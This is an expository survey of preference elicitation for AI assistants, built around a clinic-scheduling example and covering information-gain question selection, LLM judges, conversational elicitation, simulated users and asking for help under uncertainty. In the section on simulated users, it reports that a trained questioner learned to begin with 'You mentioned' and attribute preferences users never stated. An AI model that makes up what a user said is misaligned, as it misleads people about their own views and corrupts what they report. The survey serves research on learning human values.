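On the other hand, information gain is safer for a system that looks only one question ahead. The 60% reliable answer that could not change Thursday's slot on its own still carries about 0.03 bits, so it counts as some progress. Bıyık and colleagues show that a system that picks the most informative question each time can collect 95% of the information in the best possible sequence by asking three times as many questions. This holds if the response model is right and the system chooses from a finite set of questions.

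### Questions that people can answer

The question that would be most informative if the user never made mistakes can be useless with a real person. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. Their answer would be nearly random, so H(answer | w) is close to 1 bit and the question's information gain is low.

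The researchers tried both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand, which was meant to make their answers consistent, so the study provides little evidence about people who have never thought about the trade-off.

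Even when the assistant chooses questions by information gain, they get harder to answer as its estimate improves. Suppose it has narrowed w to either 0.55 or 0.65. Only a pair of requests that tie somewhere between those values can clearly distinguish them, and someone whose w is in that range is almost indifferent between the two requests. A and B tie at 0.6 and differ by half a point at 0.55 and 0.65, so the manager would pick the one she values more only 62% of the time, and her answer would provide 0.04 bits of information.

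A more extreme pair with the same tie point helps. If one request scores 9 on urgency and 1 on waiting, and the other scores 3 and 10, the difference grows to 0.75 points, her reliability rises to 68%, and the gain roughly doubles. But the assistant may have to invent such a pair, because the clinic may never receive one.

The system can also let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer, which becomes likely when the difference between the options is too small for a person to perceive. In simulations, adding it reduced the number of wrong answers, and it also stopped volume removal from choosing identical options. An "About Equal" answer still provides information about what the person values. With their formula and a threshold of one point, a manager who calls A and B about equal leaves the three candidates for w with probabilities of 6%, 59% and 34%. Her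 two contradictory answers gave similar probabilities, but "About Equal" takes one question instead of two.

The system can also ask how sure the person is. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns what vibrations people like to feel, uses their stated confidence to decide how much weight to give each comparison. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) avoids richer forms of feedback, such as sorting items into categories from poor to excellent, on the grounds that they demand more mental effort. It still asks people to choose between two options but changes the response model, so the method works with any rule for selecting questions.

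More demanding questions may still be worth the effort. In the response model of *Beyond Labels* (2026), ranking a set of items always provides more information than picking one from it, and larger sets provide more than smaller ones. When effort or time is the real constraint, *Beyond Labels* proposes maximising the bits gained per unit of effort or time. Suppose a choice between two requests gains 0.5 bits in 20 seconds and a ranking of five gains 1 bit in 60 seconds. The ranking is better if the manager will answer only one question, but if she has a fixed number of minutes, the system learns more by asking her to choose between two requests each time.

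How the system presents a question also matters. In a 12-person robot study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) found that explanations made the task feel less demanding, while a better-informed starting estimate improved the learned behaviour without changing how demanding the task felt. Participants' rankings of the four versions of the system showed no reliable favourite, but a study this small could detect only a large difference.

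### When the assumptions about the respondent fail

All of these calculations rely on a value model and a response model, either of which could be wrong. Keswani and colleagues tested the effect of such errors using artificial respondents whose true preferences they controlled. Each respondent answered 5 to 50 questions comparing pairs of cases with 3 to 15 features. The researchers then measured how often the learned weights correctly predicted the respondent's choices on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 respondents.

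They compared two active methods with random questions. The boundary method fits weights to the answers so far and asks about the pair closest to a tie under those weights. This is uncertainty sampling, used as a shortcut for removing candidates. The Bayesian method uses the information-gain rule of Houlsby and colleagues. Both active methods beat random questions in every case when preferences were stable, answers contained no errors, and the value model had the right form.

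The next respondents changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some went from weighing every feature to using only one, some did the reverse, and some switched to entirely new weights. When there were 5 features and respondents switched early to using only the most important one, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 10 more answers, while the boundary method took longer. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, neither active method regained its lead over random questions before the session ended. Both recovered well from milder changes, such as when a respondent kept only the four most important features.

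The same study tested misspecification by giving respondents preferences that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some respondents followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 regardless of their exact age. For them, the Bayesian method did slightly better than random questions when there were many features, but neither active method did better than random questions when there were few. Other respondents let one feature change the importance of another, or used features that the system could not observe. Active learning still beat random questions when there were few of these departures from the weighted sum, but its advantage shrank as their number grew.

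The effect of errors in the answers depended on their source. With response noise, the respondent has fixed weights but sometimes picks the worse option when two are close. The Bayesian method still did better than random questions when this noise was high, but the boundary method did not. With preference noise, the respondent's weights themselves vary from question to question, as if the manager's w were 0.5 one day and 0.7 the next. At almost every level of this noise, neither active method did noticeably better than random questions.

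A likely reason is that response noise matters less when the two requests in a pair are far apart, so a good rule can find questions that people answer reliably. But the effect of preference noise grows with the distance between the requests. If the manager's w moves back and forth across 0.6, her answer about any pair that ties at 0.6 will flip, however far apart the two requests are.

The results on misspecification have a different cause. Suppose the clinic manager ranks requests by urgency, except that a patient who has waited 8 or more goes ahead of anyone who has waited less. The assistant cannot represent this rule. It has settled on w = 0.8 and asks about pairs that are nearly tied at that value. At w = 0.8, a request with urgency 9 and waiting time 2 scores 7.6, and one with urgency 3 and waiting time 9 scores 4.2, so the assistant is 97% sure that the first should go ahead. The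 manager would choose the second. Asking about this pair would expose the mistake, but the assistant has almost no reason to ask because it is already so sure of the answer.

Meanwhile, the assistant collects more and more answers near its own tie line. Her rule makes some of them look inconsistent, so the assistant stays unsure about that region and asks more questions of the same kind. The final w then fits those pairs best, even though they are a poor sample of the clinic's requests. Random questions would eventually include the revealing pair, and they would fit w to the requests the clinic usually gets.

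This is a reason to use some of the questions on randomly chosen pairs, even if the assistant expects to learn little from them. Random pairs also provide a fair test, because a model's accuracy on questions it selected is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. Keswani and colleagues suggest other fixes, such as giving recent answers more weight if preferences take time to settle, or allowing for interactions between features. Most of these require the designer to know in advance which assumption will fail. People do give unstable answers to moral questions, but the simulations can't show how often a real manager would resemble any of the simulated respondents.

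### Language models in place of people

A clinic that can't spare its manager could have a language model answer most of the questions. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the selection rule interacts with the biases of a model used as a judge this way. The usual precaution is to check the judge against human answers on a representative sample and correct it. But the corrected judge may still have errors that cancel out only across that sample. Suppose it favours urgency too much in requests about knees and too little in requests about backs. If the selection rule picks mostly questions about knees, the errors no longer cancel, and the assistant learns a w that is too high.

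Their remedy is to estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together, and to choose comparisons by how much they reveal about the preferences after accounting for the bias. A comparison that looks informative helps little if a change in w and a change in the judge's bias would produce the same answers. The method also prioritizes errors that would affect what the system does. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues described a similar separation between the parameters a system needs to learn and those it only has to account for.

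Du and colleagues tested the method on archived comparisons of chatbot replies with 17 language-model judges. They measured regret, the loss from acting on the learned preferences instead of on a reference model fitted to human choices. Regret, in thousandths, was 1.99 for their method, 29% lower than the 2.81 for an otherwise identical method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. Random selection had a regret of 4.88. Entropy sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, raised regret from the starting estimate's 8.86 to 13.42.

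The methods differed much less in how well they predicted people's actual choices. Accuracy was 58.3% with the new method, 58.2% with random selection and 57.1% with entropy sampling. The large differences in regret depend on the reference model representing the people well.

The method also needs past comparisons that both people and the judge have answered, because it uses them to learn the form of the judge's bias. In a simulation with few past comparisons, the version that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons did better. The two performed about equally when there were as many past comparisons as new ones, and the new method did better when there were twice as many. A clinic that has just installed its assistant would have no past comparisons, so its manager would need to answer some first.

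## How do language models elicit preferences in conversation?

So far, the clinic's manager has only chosen between two requests, using two scores that the designer picked. Her choices are easy to calculate with, but she has no way to say that the scores leave something out. A language model can let her answer in her own words, with reasons and exceptions. It can ask an open question, such as what makes one routine request more pressing than another, or invent a case the clinic has never seen to find out where a rule she has just stated stops applying.

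Answers in a participant's own words can raise considerations that the question left out. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 was exploring when a participant thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and it asked about someone who steals from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant found this acceptable but added that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong, though the question hadn't mentioned revenge. A fixed list of cases would have recorded only a yes and missed the role of motive, unless its designer had already thought of it.

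The drawback of free text is that it has no ready-made response model, like the response curve, to give the probability that a manager with w = 0.5 would say "mostly pain, but it depends". A language model can read the whole conversation and predict what she wants, but this doesn't produce explicit probabilities that show how uncertain the prediction is or which question would reduce the uncertainty most.

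### A short dialogue at the clinic

Suppose the assistant starts with its three equally likely candidates for w (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) and asks what makes one routine request more pressing than another. The manager replies that pain and risk matter most, but that she hates it when the clinic postpones the same patient twice.

The first half of her reply is evidence about w. To use it, the assistant has a language model estimate how likely a manager with each weight would be to say this. Say the estimates are in the ratio 1 to 2.5 to 4, which raises the average w from 0.50 to 0.62. The second half doesn't fit the formula at all, so the assistant adds a feature, s, for the number of times the clinic has postponed a request, with its own weight c:

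v = w*u + (1 − w)*t + c*s

The assistant starts by treating 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely values of c. It includes 0 because people sometimes mention considerations that don't affect their choices.

Next, it invents a pair of requests to learn about c. Request E has an urgency of 7 and no postponements, request F has an urgency of 5 and two postponements, and both score 5 on waiting time. E's value minus F's is 2w − 2c, so F comes first if c is larger than w. She picks F. With b = 1, the probability that c is zero falls from 33% to 13%. The average w also falls slightly, because a manager who cares less about urgency is more likely to pick F.

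The assistant then asks whether anything overrides these considerations. She says that patients who need an interpreter have to come on Thursdays. This constraint comes from the interpreter's working hours, not her preferences, so it should become a rule about which slots those patients can take. If the assistant gave "needs an interpreter" a weight instead, it would move these patients up or down the list for no good reason.

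Finally, it asks her to compare A and B, neither of which the clinic has postponed, and she picks A.

| Question | What the answer changes | Average w | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | 0.50 | No such feature |
| What makes a request pressing? | Raises w and adds postponements | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| E or F? | Raises c and slightly lowers w | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| Does anything override this? | Adds a rule about Thursdays | 0.60 | 1.38 |
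| A or B? | Raises w and slightly raises c | 0.74 | 1.43 |

The figures for the two comparisons follow from the response curve. The 0.62 depends on the language model's estimates, which nobody has checked. A ratio of 1 to 1.5 to 2 would have given 0.57. The language model also had to identify postponements, but not the interpreter's hours, as a matter of preference.

### Letting the model write its own questions

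Li and colleagues developed generative active task elicitation (GATE), which involves no training. They instructed GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could, given the conversation so far. One version produced invented cases for the person to judge, another produced yes-or-no questions, and a third produced open-ended questions. They measured how much reading the conversation raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's real judgements of new cases, with extra credit for improving early.

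The study had 388 human participants, with about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which articles to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and what counts as a valid email address. The main baseline was a paragraph participants wrote about their own preferences. The researchers counted 7 of 10 comparisons in which GATE did better than the paragraph. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three topics, although the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance.

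For articles, GATE also did significantly better than having people label examples, whether the system picked the examples at random or by an active-learning rule. That rule only spread the questions across different kinds of article, so the comparison doesn't show how GATE would do against a rule that picks questions by information gain.

People's written descriptions were less complete than they had thought. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For articles, participants gave their paragraph an average of 5.3 out of 7 for how well it covered their preferences before they saw the test cases, and 3.9 afterwards. A clinic manager who writes down her ranking policy could be similarly overconfident, and she might find the gaps by considering invented cases before any patients are affected.

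### Putting the uncertainty back

A system can restore explicit uncertainty by having the language model propose several questions and a program choose among them. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) tested this method, which required no training, on 150 shopping tasks. In each task, the user wanted one of ten similar products. GPT-4 wrote eight yes-or-no questions and predicted how someone who wanted each product would answer them. The program then chose the question with the highest information gain.

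When GPT-4 also played the customer, the method was more successful after three questions than either baseline was after four. The baselines were GPT-4 acting as a salesperson and GPT-4 instructed to reason about what to ask. But because the program treats every answer as certain, it permanently rules out the right product if GPT-4 wrongly predicts how a buyer would answer.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) kept the response curve, which allows for errors. Its system, OPEN, first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. A Bayesian program keeps probabilities for the ten weights, with a wider starting range for the features GPT-4 ranked higher. It considers comparisons between options with two features each and picks the comparison with the highest information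 gain. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question, with two invented articles as illustrations, and the program updates the weights after the user chooses.

The researchers tested six combinations of questioning and prediction methods, with about 40 human participants for each. People answered questions for five minutes, then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. The full OPEN system improved its predictions the most, taking speed into account. Results were worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, and also when it made the predictions from answers to OPEN's questions. Having good answers in the conversation therefore doesn't ensure that a language model will weigh them well. People also specified their preferences much less accurately when they had to interpret raw lists of features instead of questions phrased by the language model.

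Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. If the same is true at the clinic, the manager's remark that pain matters most is weaker evidence about w than her choice between A and B. The dialogue's update treats it as weaker, since the remark favoured w = 0.8 over w = 0.2 by 4 to 1, whereas choosing A favoured it by about 49 to 1.

To recover the uncertainty, OPEN gives up much of the freedom of conversation. GPT-4 fixes the list of features before the person answers any questions, and the person can only choose between two options. If postponements aren't on the list, the manager can't add them. When GPT-4 made all the predictions, open questions did far better than comparisons, which suggests that free answers contain helpful information that OPEN can't use. Handa and colleagues propose letting the system add features during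 the conversation, as the clinic's assistant did, but they haven't tested this.

Free conversation with GPT-4 had its own problems in their study. Some participants complained of repeated questions, and one felt the chatbot ignored their answers "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. Gemini 2.0 sorts the entries from general to specific and writes questions about them. The researchers then remove the answers one at a time, beginning with the most specific. Each removal creates a training example, with the incomplete profile as the input and the question that would recover the missing information as the correct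 output. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learned from these examples to ask about genres first, then directors, then special effects.

In the test, the trained model began with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers measured how closely the wording of the rebuilt profile matched the original. Training raised the model's score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures of overlap. The researchers don't report how many profiles they used. A language model had written the original profiles from people's film ratings, and those people did not answer any questions themselves.

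This training rewards the model for recovering the whole profile, including entries that would not affect a recommendation. It also teaches the model to ask about the kinds of things that existing profiles record, which does little to help it discover considerations that nobody has written down.

*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) trains a questioner model on whole sequences of questions. One language model plays a person with a written persona, and GPT-4, which is given the persona, writes an ideal reply to that person's request. The questioner, which isn't given the persona, has ten practice conversations about the request, and the program scores each by how probable it makes the ideal reply. The questioner first learns to imitate the best conversation, then to favour the best over the worst. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, learned only from the best conversations, so it had no training signal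 against irrelevant questions. TO-GATE also trains the final reply separately because, as Dou and Liu note in the version published in 2026, a conversation can mislead the model when it answers.

Dou and Liu tested TO-GATE with 10 simulated people and 50 requests kept out of training. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of the untrained model, and preferred TO-GATE's 83% of the time and STaR-GATE's 74%. But TO-GATE won 90% of its comparisons with the two replies in one order and 76% in the other, a larger gap than the nine points between the methods. Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, though a judge so sensitive to order may have other biases. GPT-4 also wrote the ideal replies that guided the training, so the result may partly reflect its own preferences about how to answer.

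### Users with no history

A new user has no profile to draw on, and telling a model to ask questions can make its replies worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences led to replies that fitted the user worse than generic ones. The paper's method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone may well want formal definitions. CAPE asks a new user about 5 of 15 possible preferences and uses these correlations to predict the rest.

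The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. They had 100 problems of each kind, with 50 simulated users per problem, and kept a fifth of the problems for testing. GPT-4.1 wrote a reply based on each predicted profile and then judged how well the reply fitted the user. Scores are scaled so that a reply written without preference information gets 0% and one written with the user's full profile gets 100%. The table averages the results across the four kinds of problem.

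| Method | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model with instructions to ask | 5 | 25% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 69% |
| The average profile for everyone | 0 | 76% |
| CAPE | 5 | 81% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning, and rewarded only for how well its final reply fitted the user, did worse on average than a system that asked no questions. It had largely learned to ask scripted questions. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions. CAPE's five questions added about five points to the score for the average profile.

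CAPE's choice of questions had little effect. On the judge's raw five-point scale, randomly chosen questions scored within 0.01 of those chosen by the best selection rule. In another comparison, adaptive selection with five questions did about as well as random selection with six. Most of CAPE's advantage came from using each answer to predict other preferences, so the quality of the data about other users may matter more than the selection rule.

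A new clinic could benefit from the same approach if enough other clinics had complete profiles. But the assistant would still tend to guess wrongly about an unusual clinic's preferences when it hadn't asked about them, as in the model by Park and colleagues. CAPE also works from a fixed list of preferences, so it could learn how much this manager cares about postponements only if the list already included them.

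### What simulated users leave out

Only the GATE and OPEN results come from human participants. Both studies used GPT-4, held five-minute sessions and recruited English speakers in the United States. Their only moral topic was stealing bread. Li and colleagues had 121 participants for that topic and could not establish a clear advantage over written paragraphs. Neither study tested a decision like the clinic's, in which the person answering sets priorities for other people.

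The other results come from simulated users, which are language models answering in place of people. Simulated users cost little to run, and researchers can compare a system's estimate of a user's preferences with the profile that determines that user's answers. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to find faults in a method before asking people to spend time on it.

A simulated user's preferences are set before the first question, so it never forms a preference while answering, as a manager might. Bose and colleagues and Montazeralghaem and colleagues instructed their simulated users to say they had no preference, or didn't know, when a question fell outside their profile. Because the profile stays the same whatever the system asks, these tests can't detect whether the system's questions would change a real person's priorities. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences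 can be noisy, inconsistent or changing, and that they didn't test for this.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable. In a separate experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a questioner with a simulated user that elaborated on its answers. The questioner learned to begin with "You mentioned" and then name a preference the user had never expressed. The simulated user accepted these claims, so training didn't correct the habit. A real clinic manager might object, or she might assume she had said it and answer accordingly.

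Li and colleagues checked whether results with simulated users matched those with people. To simulate users, they gave GPT-4 short biographies for the article task and moral outlooks, such as Kantianism, for the bread task. The methods that worked better with these personas generally worked better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona description may miss the subtleties of people's moral judgements. The check covered only a few methods per topic, so the agreement on articles and email addresses is also tentative. Since w is a moral weight, a question's success with simulated managers would be weak evidence that it would work with a real one.

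## How much can a restricted deployment teach about values outside it?

Once the assistant's estimate of w has settled, the clinic may want to lift one of the limits on its use. Whether the manager's old answers still help depends on which limit the clinic lifts, because each one has kept different evidence out of the data.

### What each restriction leaves out

| Limit | At the clinic | Harm it prevents | What stays unknown |
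|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Routine requests only | A wrong w cannot delay emergency care | How staff weigh urgency when a delay is dangerous |
| Users | One manager answers, for one clinic | A misreading of her priorities affects one clinic's patients | Whether other managers share her priorities |
| Permitted actions | The assistant ranks but cannot book or cancel | The receptionist can fix a bad order before any patient hears of it | What staff think of acts such as moving a patient who already has a slot |
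| Duration | A three-month trial | Errors stop piling up when the trial ends | Winter pressures, and slow effects such as the same patients losing out every month |

Designers usually exclude a task because mistakes in it would be serious, so the data lack the cases in which the clinic's values matter most. Limiting the assistant's permitted actions causes a different problem. The manager's w may stay the same when the assistant starts booking appointments itself, but a wrong order that used to waste a minute of the receptionist's time can now make a patient wait an extra week. An assistant that still judged mistakes by their old consequences would ask too few questions, even with a good estimate of w.

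Extending a deployment to new users may be a bigger step than extending it to new tasks. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-generated interfaces with questions and alternative layouts built in. Responses to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. Three people then used such interfaces for three days, and their preferences about how the system should ask became more definite, a change that a one-day trial would have missed. Both studies were very small and dealt with screen design, so they are only weak evidence about clinics.

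### A weight that routine requests never reveal

Suppose the clinic's intake form raises a patient's urgency score as they wait, so that every request reaches the assistant with u equal to t. The formula then becomes

v = w*u + (1 − w)*u = u

and w drops out. Every candidate value of w predicts the same choices, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities where they started, however many choices the assistant observes. Inside this clinic the gap does no harm, since the assistant ranks requests correctly at any w. It starts to matter at a clinic whose form scores urgency and waiting time separately.

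The same is true whenever the two scores differ by a constant amount. If urgency is always two points higher than waiting time, then v = t + 2w, and adding 2w to every request doesn't change the order of the list. For w to affect the order, the difference between the scores has to vary from request to request.

A hypothetical pair of requests supplies that variation. A request with u = 8 and t = 2 is worth 2 + 6w, and one with u = 3 and t = 9 is worth 9 − 6w, so the first is worth more only if w exceeds 7/12, or about 0.58. In this example, the assistant starts by treating 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as equally likely values of w. If the manager picks the first request, the standard response curve with b = 1 gives these values probabilities of 1%, 22% and 77%, and the average w rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

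The assistant also learns little about w from real choices when the two scores are nearly equal. If they never differ by more than half a point, a choice between two requests adds at most 0.25 to precision, as measured by p(1 − p)s² from D-optimal design, while the hypothetical pair adds about 28 at w = 0.5. The assistant would therefore need more than a hundred real choices to learn as much about w as it learns from one hypothetical answer, assuming that the manager answers hypothetical questions as she would decide real ones.

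### One set of values, many tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a general form of this problem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from what they do. A single task is never enough to settle this, because infinitely many sets of values would produce the same behaviour. Amin and colleagues therefore have a person and an agent face a series of tasks. They split the person's reward into a known part specific to each task and an unknown part that stays the same across all of them. In parallel parking, the known part rewards getting into the space. The unknown part includes consideration for other drivers, which an agent would fail to show if it parked neatly but boxed them in.

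If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown part by repeated halving. At the clinic, the assistant would ask about a pair that ties at w = 0.5, then one that ties at 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer, and so on. Seven answers would locate w to within 0.01 if the manager never erred and the assistant could invent any pair.

In a deployment, the tasks come from the world. In Amin and colleagues' method, the agent acts on its best guess, and the person shows it the right behaviour only when its own falls short by more than a set tolerance. The agent keeps a region of possible weights, uses the centre as its best guess, and cuts away part of the region after each correction. The proof gives a formula for the maximum number of corrections the agent can need. With a tolerance of 0.1, weights between −1 and 1, and features whose sizes add up to at most 1, that maximum is about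 48 for two unknown weights and about 1,065 for ten.

A long run without mistakes does not mean that the agent has found the weights. At the clinic where u equals t, the assistant makes no mistakes from the first day, so it receives no corrections and has no information about w. According to Amin and colleagues, the absence of mistakes identifies the weights only when no possible task could produce another mistake. A restricted deployment can show that mistakes have stopped on the tasks it contains. Amin and colleagues also prove that an agent confined to one environment may never learn the weight on a feature that is the same across all its options, even if it can add any rewards it chooses to those options.

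The ceiling on corrections depends on the person having the same values in every task, noticing every mistake above the tolerance and demonstrating the best behaviour. The first assumption fails at a second clinic with a different manager. It may also fail for the same manager if she weighs waiting time differently for children and the assistant has no feature for age. The ceiling also limits only the number of mistakes, so a knee appointment that comes a week late counts the same as a missed cancer referral if both exceed the tolerance.

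### Asking about imagined cases

The agent can also ask before it acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the trolley problem, in which a conductor can divert a train from several people towards one. Suppose an agent has only seen cases in which one track was empty or the train was already heading for the smaller group. In all these cases, someone who wants to minimise deaths would make the same choices as someone who refuses to divert a train towards anybody. They disagree only when the train is heading for the larger group and the other track also has people on it.

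Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment behaves, then uses it to generate imagined sequences of events. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The system looks for sequences on which the networks disagree, those they rate highest, those they rate lowest, and those least like earlier ones. If a highly rated sequence shows bad behaviour, the user can correct the score before the agent acts on it.

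In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Two comparison methods used only questions about behaviour the agent had tried in the training environment. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's questions covered imagined positions all over the map. It identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

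The imagined cases are limited by what the model that generates them has learned. In another test, the training environment contained handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and the test environment those from 0 to 4, but the model that generated the imagined digits had been trained on all ten. The clinic's assistant would likewise need information about what children's requests look like before it could ask a useful question about one. ReQueST got this kind of information by taking random actions, which can lead to unsafe situations.

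Making questions more informative can also make them less realistic. In the navigation task, ReQueST succeeded only when it could ask about positions the agent could not have reached in training. In a car-racing game, where training and testing were alike, realistic sequences worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find strange cases hard to interpret. At the clinic, comparing (10, 0) with (0, 10) would in theory reveal more about w than comparing (8, 2) with (3, 9), but the manager may be unable to picture a patient whose request has no urgency.

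None of this establishes that people's answers about imagined cases match what they do in real ones, because the users in these tests were simulated and applied the same true reward to both. A manager who puts (8, 2) ahead of (3, 9) in a hypothetical question does not have to telephone the patient who has waited longer, so she might choose differently in a real case. The clinic can't check her answer against its records if every past request had u equal to t, because any manager who puts higher scores first would agree with all the past decisions, whatever her w. Her answer can first be tested when a request arrives from outside the restriction.

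### What an hour of interviewing predicts

Perhaps the assistant could instead learn enough about the manager to predict her judgement on matters it never asked about. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested a similar idea with 46 adults. A language model interviewed each of them for about an hour, asking ten open questions about different aspects of their psychology and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values or obligations conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers from the transcripts.

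| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer, without GPT-5 | 40.7% |

The interviews made no reliable difference. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Adaptive follow-ups did no better than fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both.

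To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the other options. In a second check, the same model read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions, and found relevant material for about half of the dilemmas. In those cases, the option favoured by the material matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. No human reviewed these judgments, although a model from another company reached similar conclusions.

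The transcripts did contain information about personality. With the follow-ups included, GPT-5 guessed a participant's Myers-Briggs type within two tries 54% of the time, up from 33%. But people who describe their fears and principles seldom say what they would do when two principles conflict. In only nine of 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma, the transcript contained an explicit statement about that kind of situation.

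The interviews were about people's lives in general, so the result is evidence against inferring from the manager's general outlook how she would rank a child against an adult, but not against asking her directly about pairs of appointment requests. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so even accurate predictions would not have shown what people do when the choice is real. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the decisions in question, with an emphasis on what people have done in the past. Their fixed follow-ups partly did this without improving the predictions, so the recommendation still needs to be tested. Until then, they advise against letting an agent make value-laden choices for someone without checking with that person.

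### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

To check back, the assistant must recognise when it might be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which gives a robot a statistical rule for this. A language model proposes several next steps and assigns a confidence to each. Those confidences may be badly off, so the method compares them with cases whose right answers are known, a technique called conformal prediction.

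Suppose the clinic has 99 past decisions and wants the assistant to be right 90% of the time. For each decision, the assistant looks up the confidence it gave to the order the manager chose. The tenth-lowest of these confidences, say 0.30, becomes the cut-off. For a new pair, the assistant keeps every order whose confidence is at least 0.30. If its confidences are 0.75 and 0.25, it keeps one order and acts on it. If they are 0.60 and 0.40, it keeps both and asks. The kept orders will include the manager's choice at least 90% of the time, on average over possible sets of past decisions. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the particular set of cases they collected.

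In a trial where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, the target success rate was 75%. The robot achieved 74%, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help, but it asked in 92% of the trials. The method's guarantee still holds with a weaker language model because the robot asks more questions. In a set of kitchen tasks, a robot using GPT-3.5 still met the target but needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with its usual model. *LBAP*, a 2024 follow-up, takes account of whether an action is feasible, which can bring the planner's confidence closer to its real chance of success.

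The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. It also requires the person to give correct help, the text description to contain everything relevant about the scene, and the robot to be able to carry out the chosen action. Moving the assistant to a second clinic breaks the first requirement. If the language model is as confident about the new requests as it was about the old ones, the assistant will keep a single order and act on it, and the guarantee will no longer limit how often it is wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so if one request in twenty concerned a child, the assistant could get all of those wrong and still meet a 90% target.

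### When a mistake cannot be undone

An error rate of one in ten is tolerable if the receptionist can correct each error. Permanent harm requires a stricter standard because small risks add up. An agent that avoids disaster with 99.9% probability at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand decisions without one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can shrink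 towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to performing nearly as well as the mentor overall. The agent first works out what it would do by default, then looks for an earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one that is similar enough, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks.

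The agent's questions become rarer only slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 100,000 questions over a million decisions if each decision is described by two features, and more than half a million if each is described by ten.

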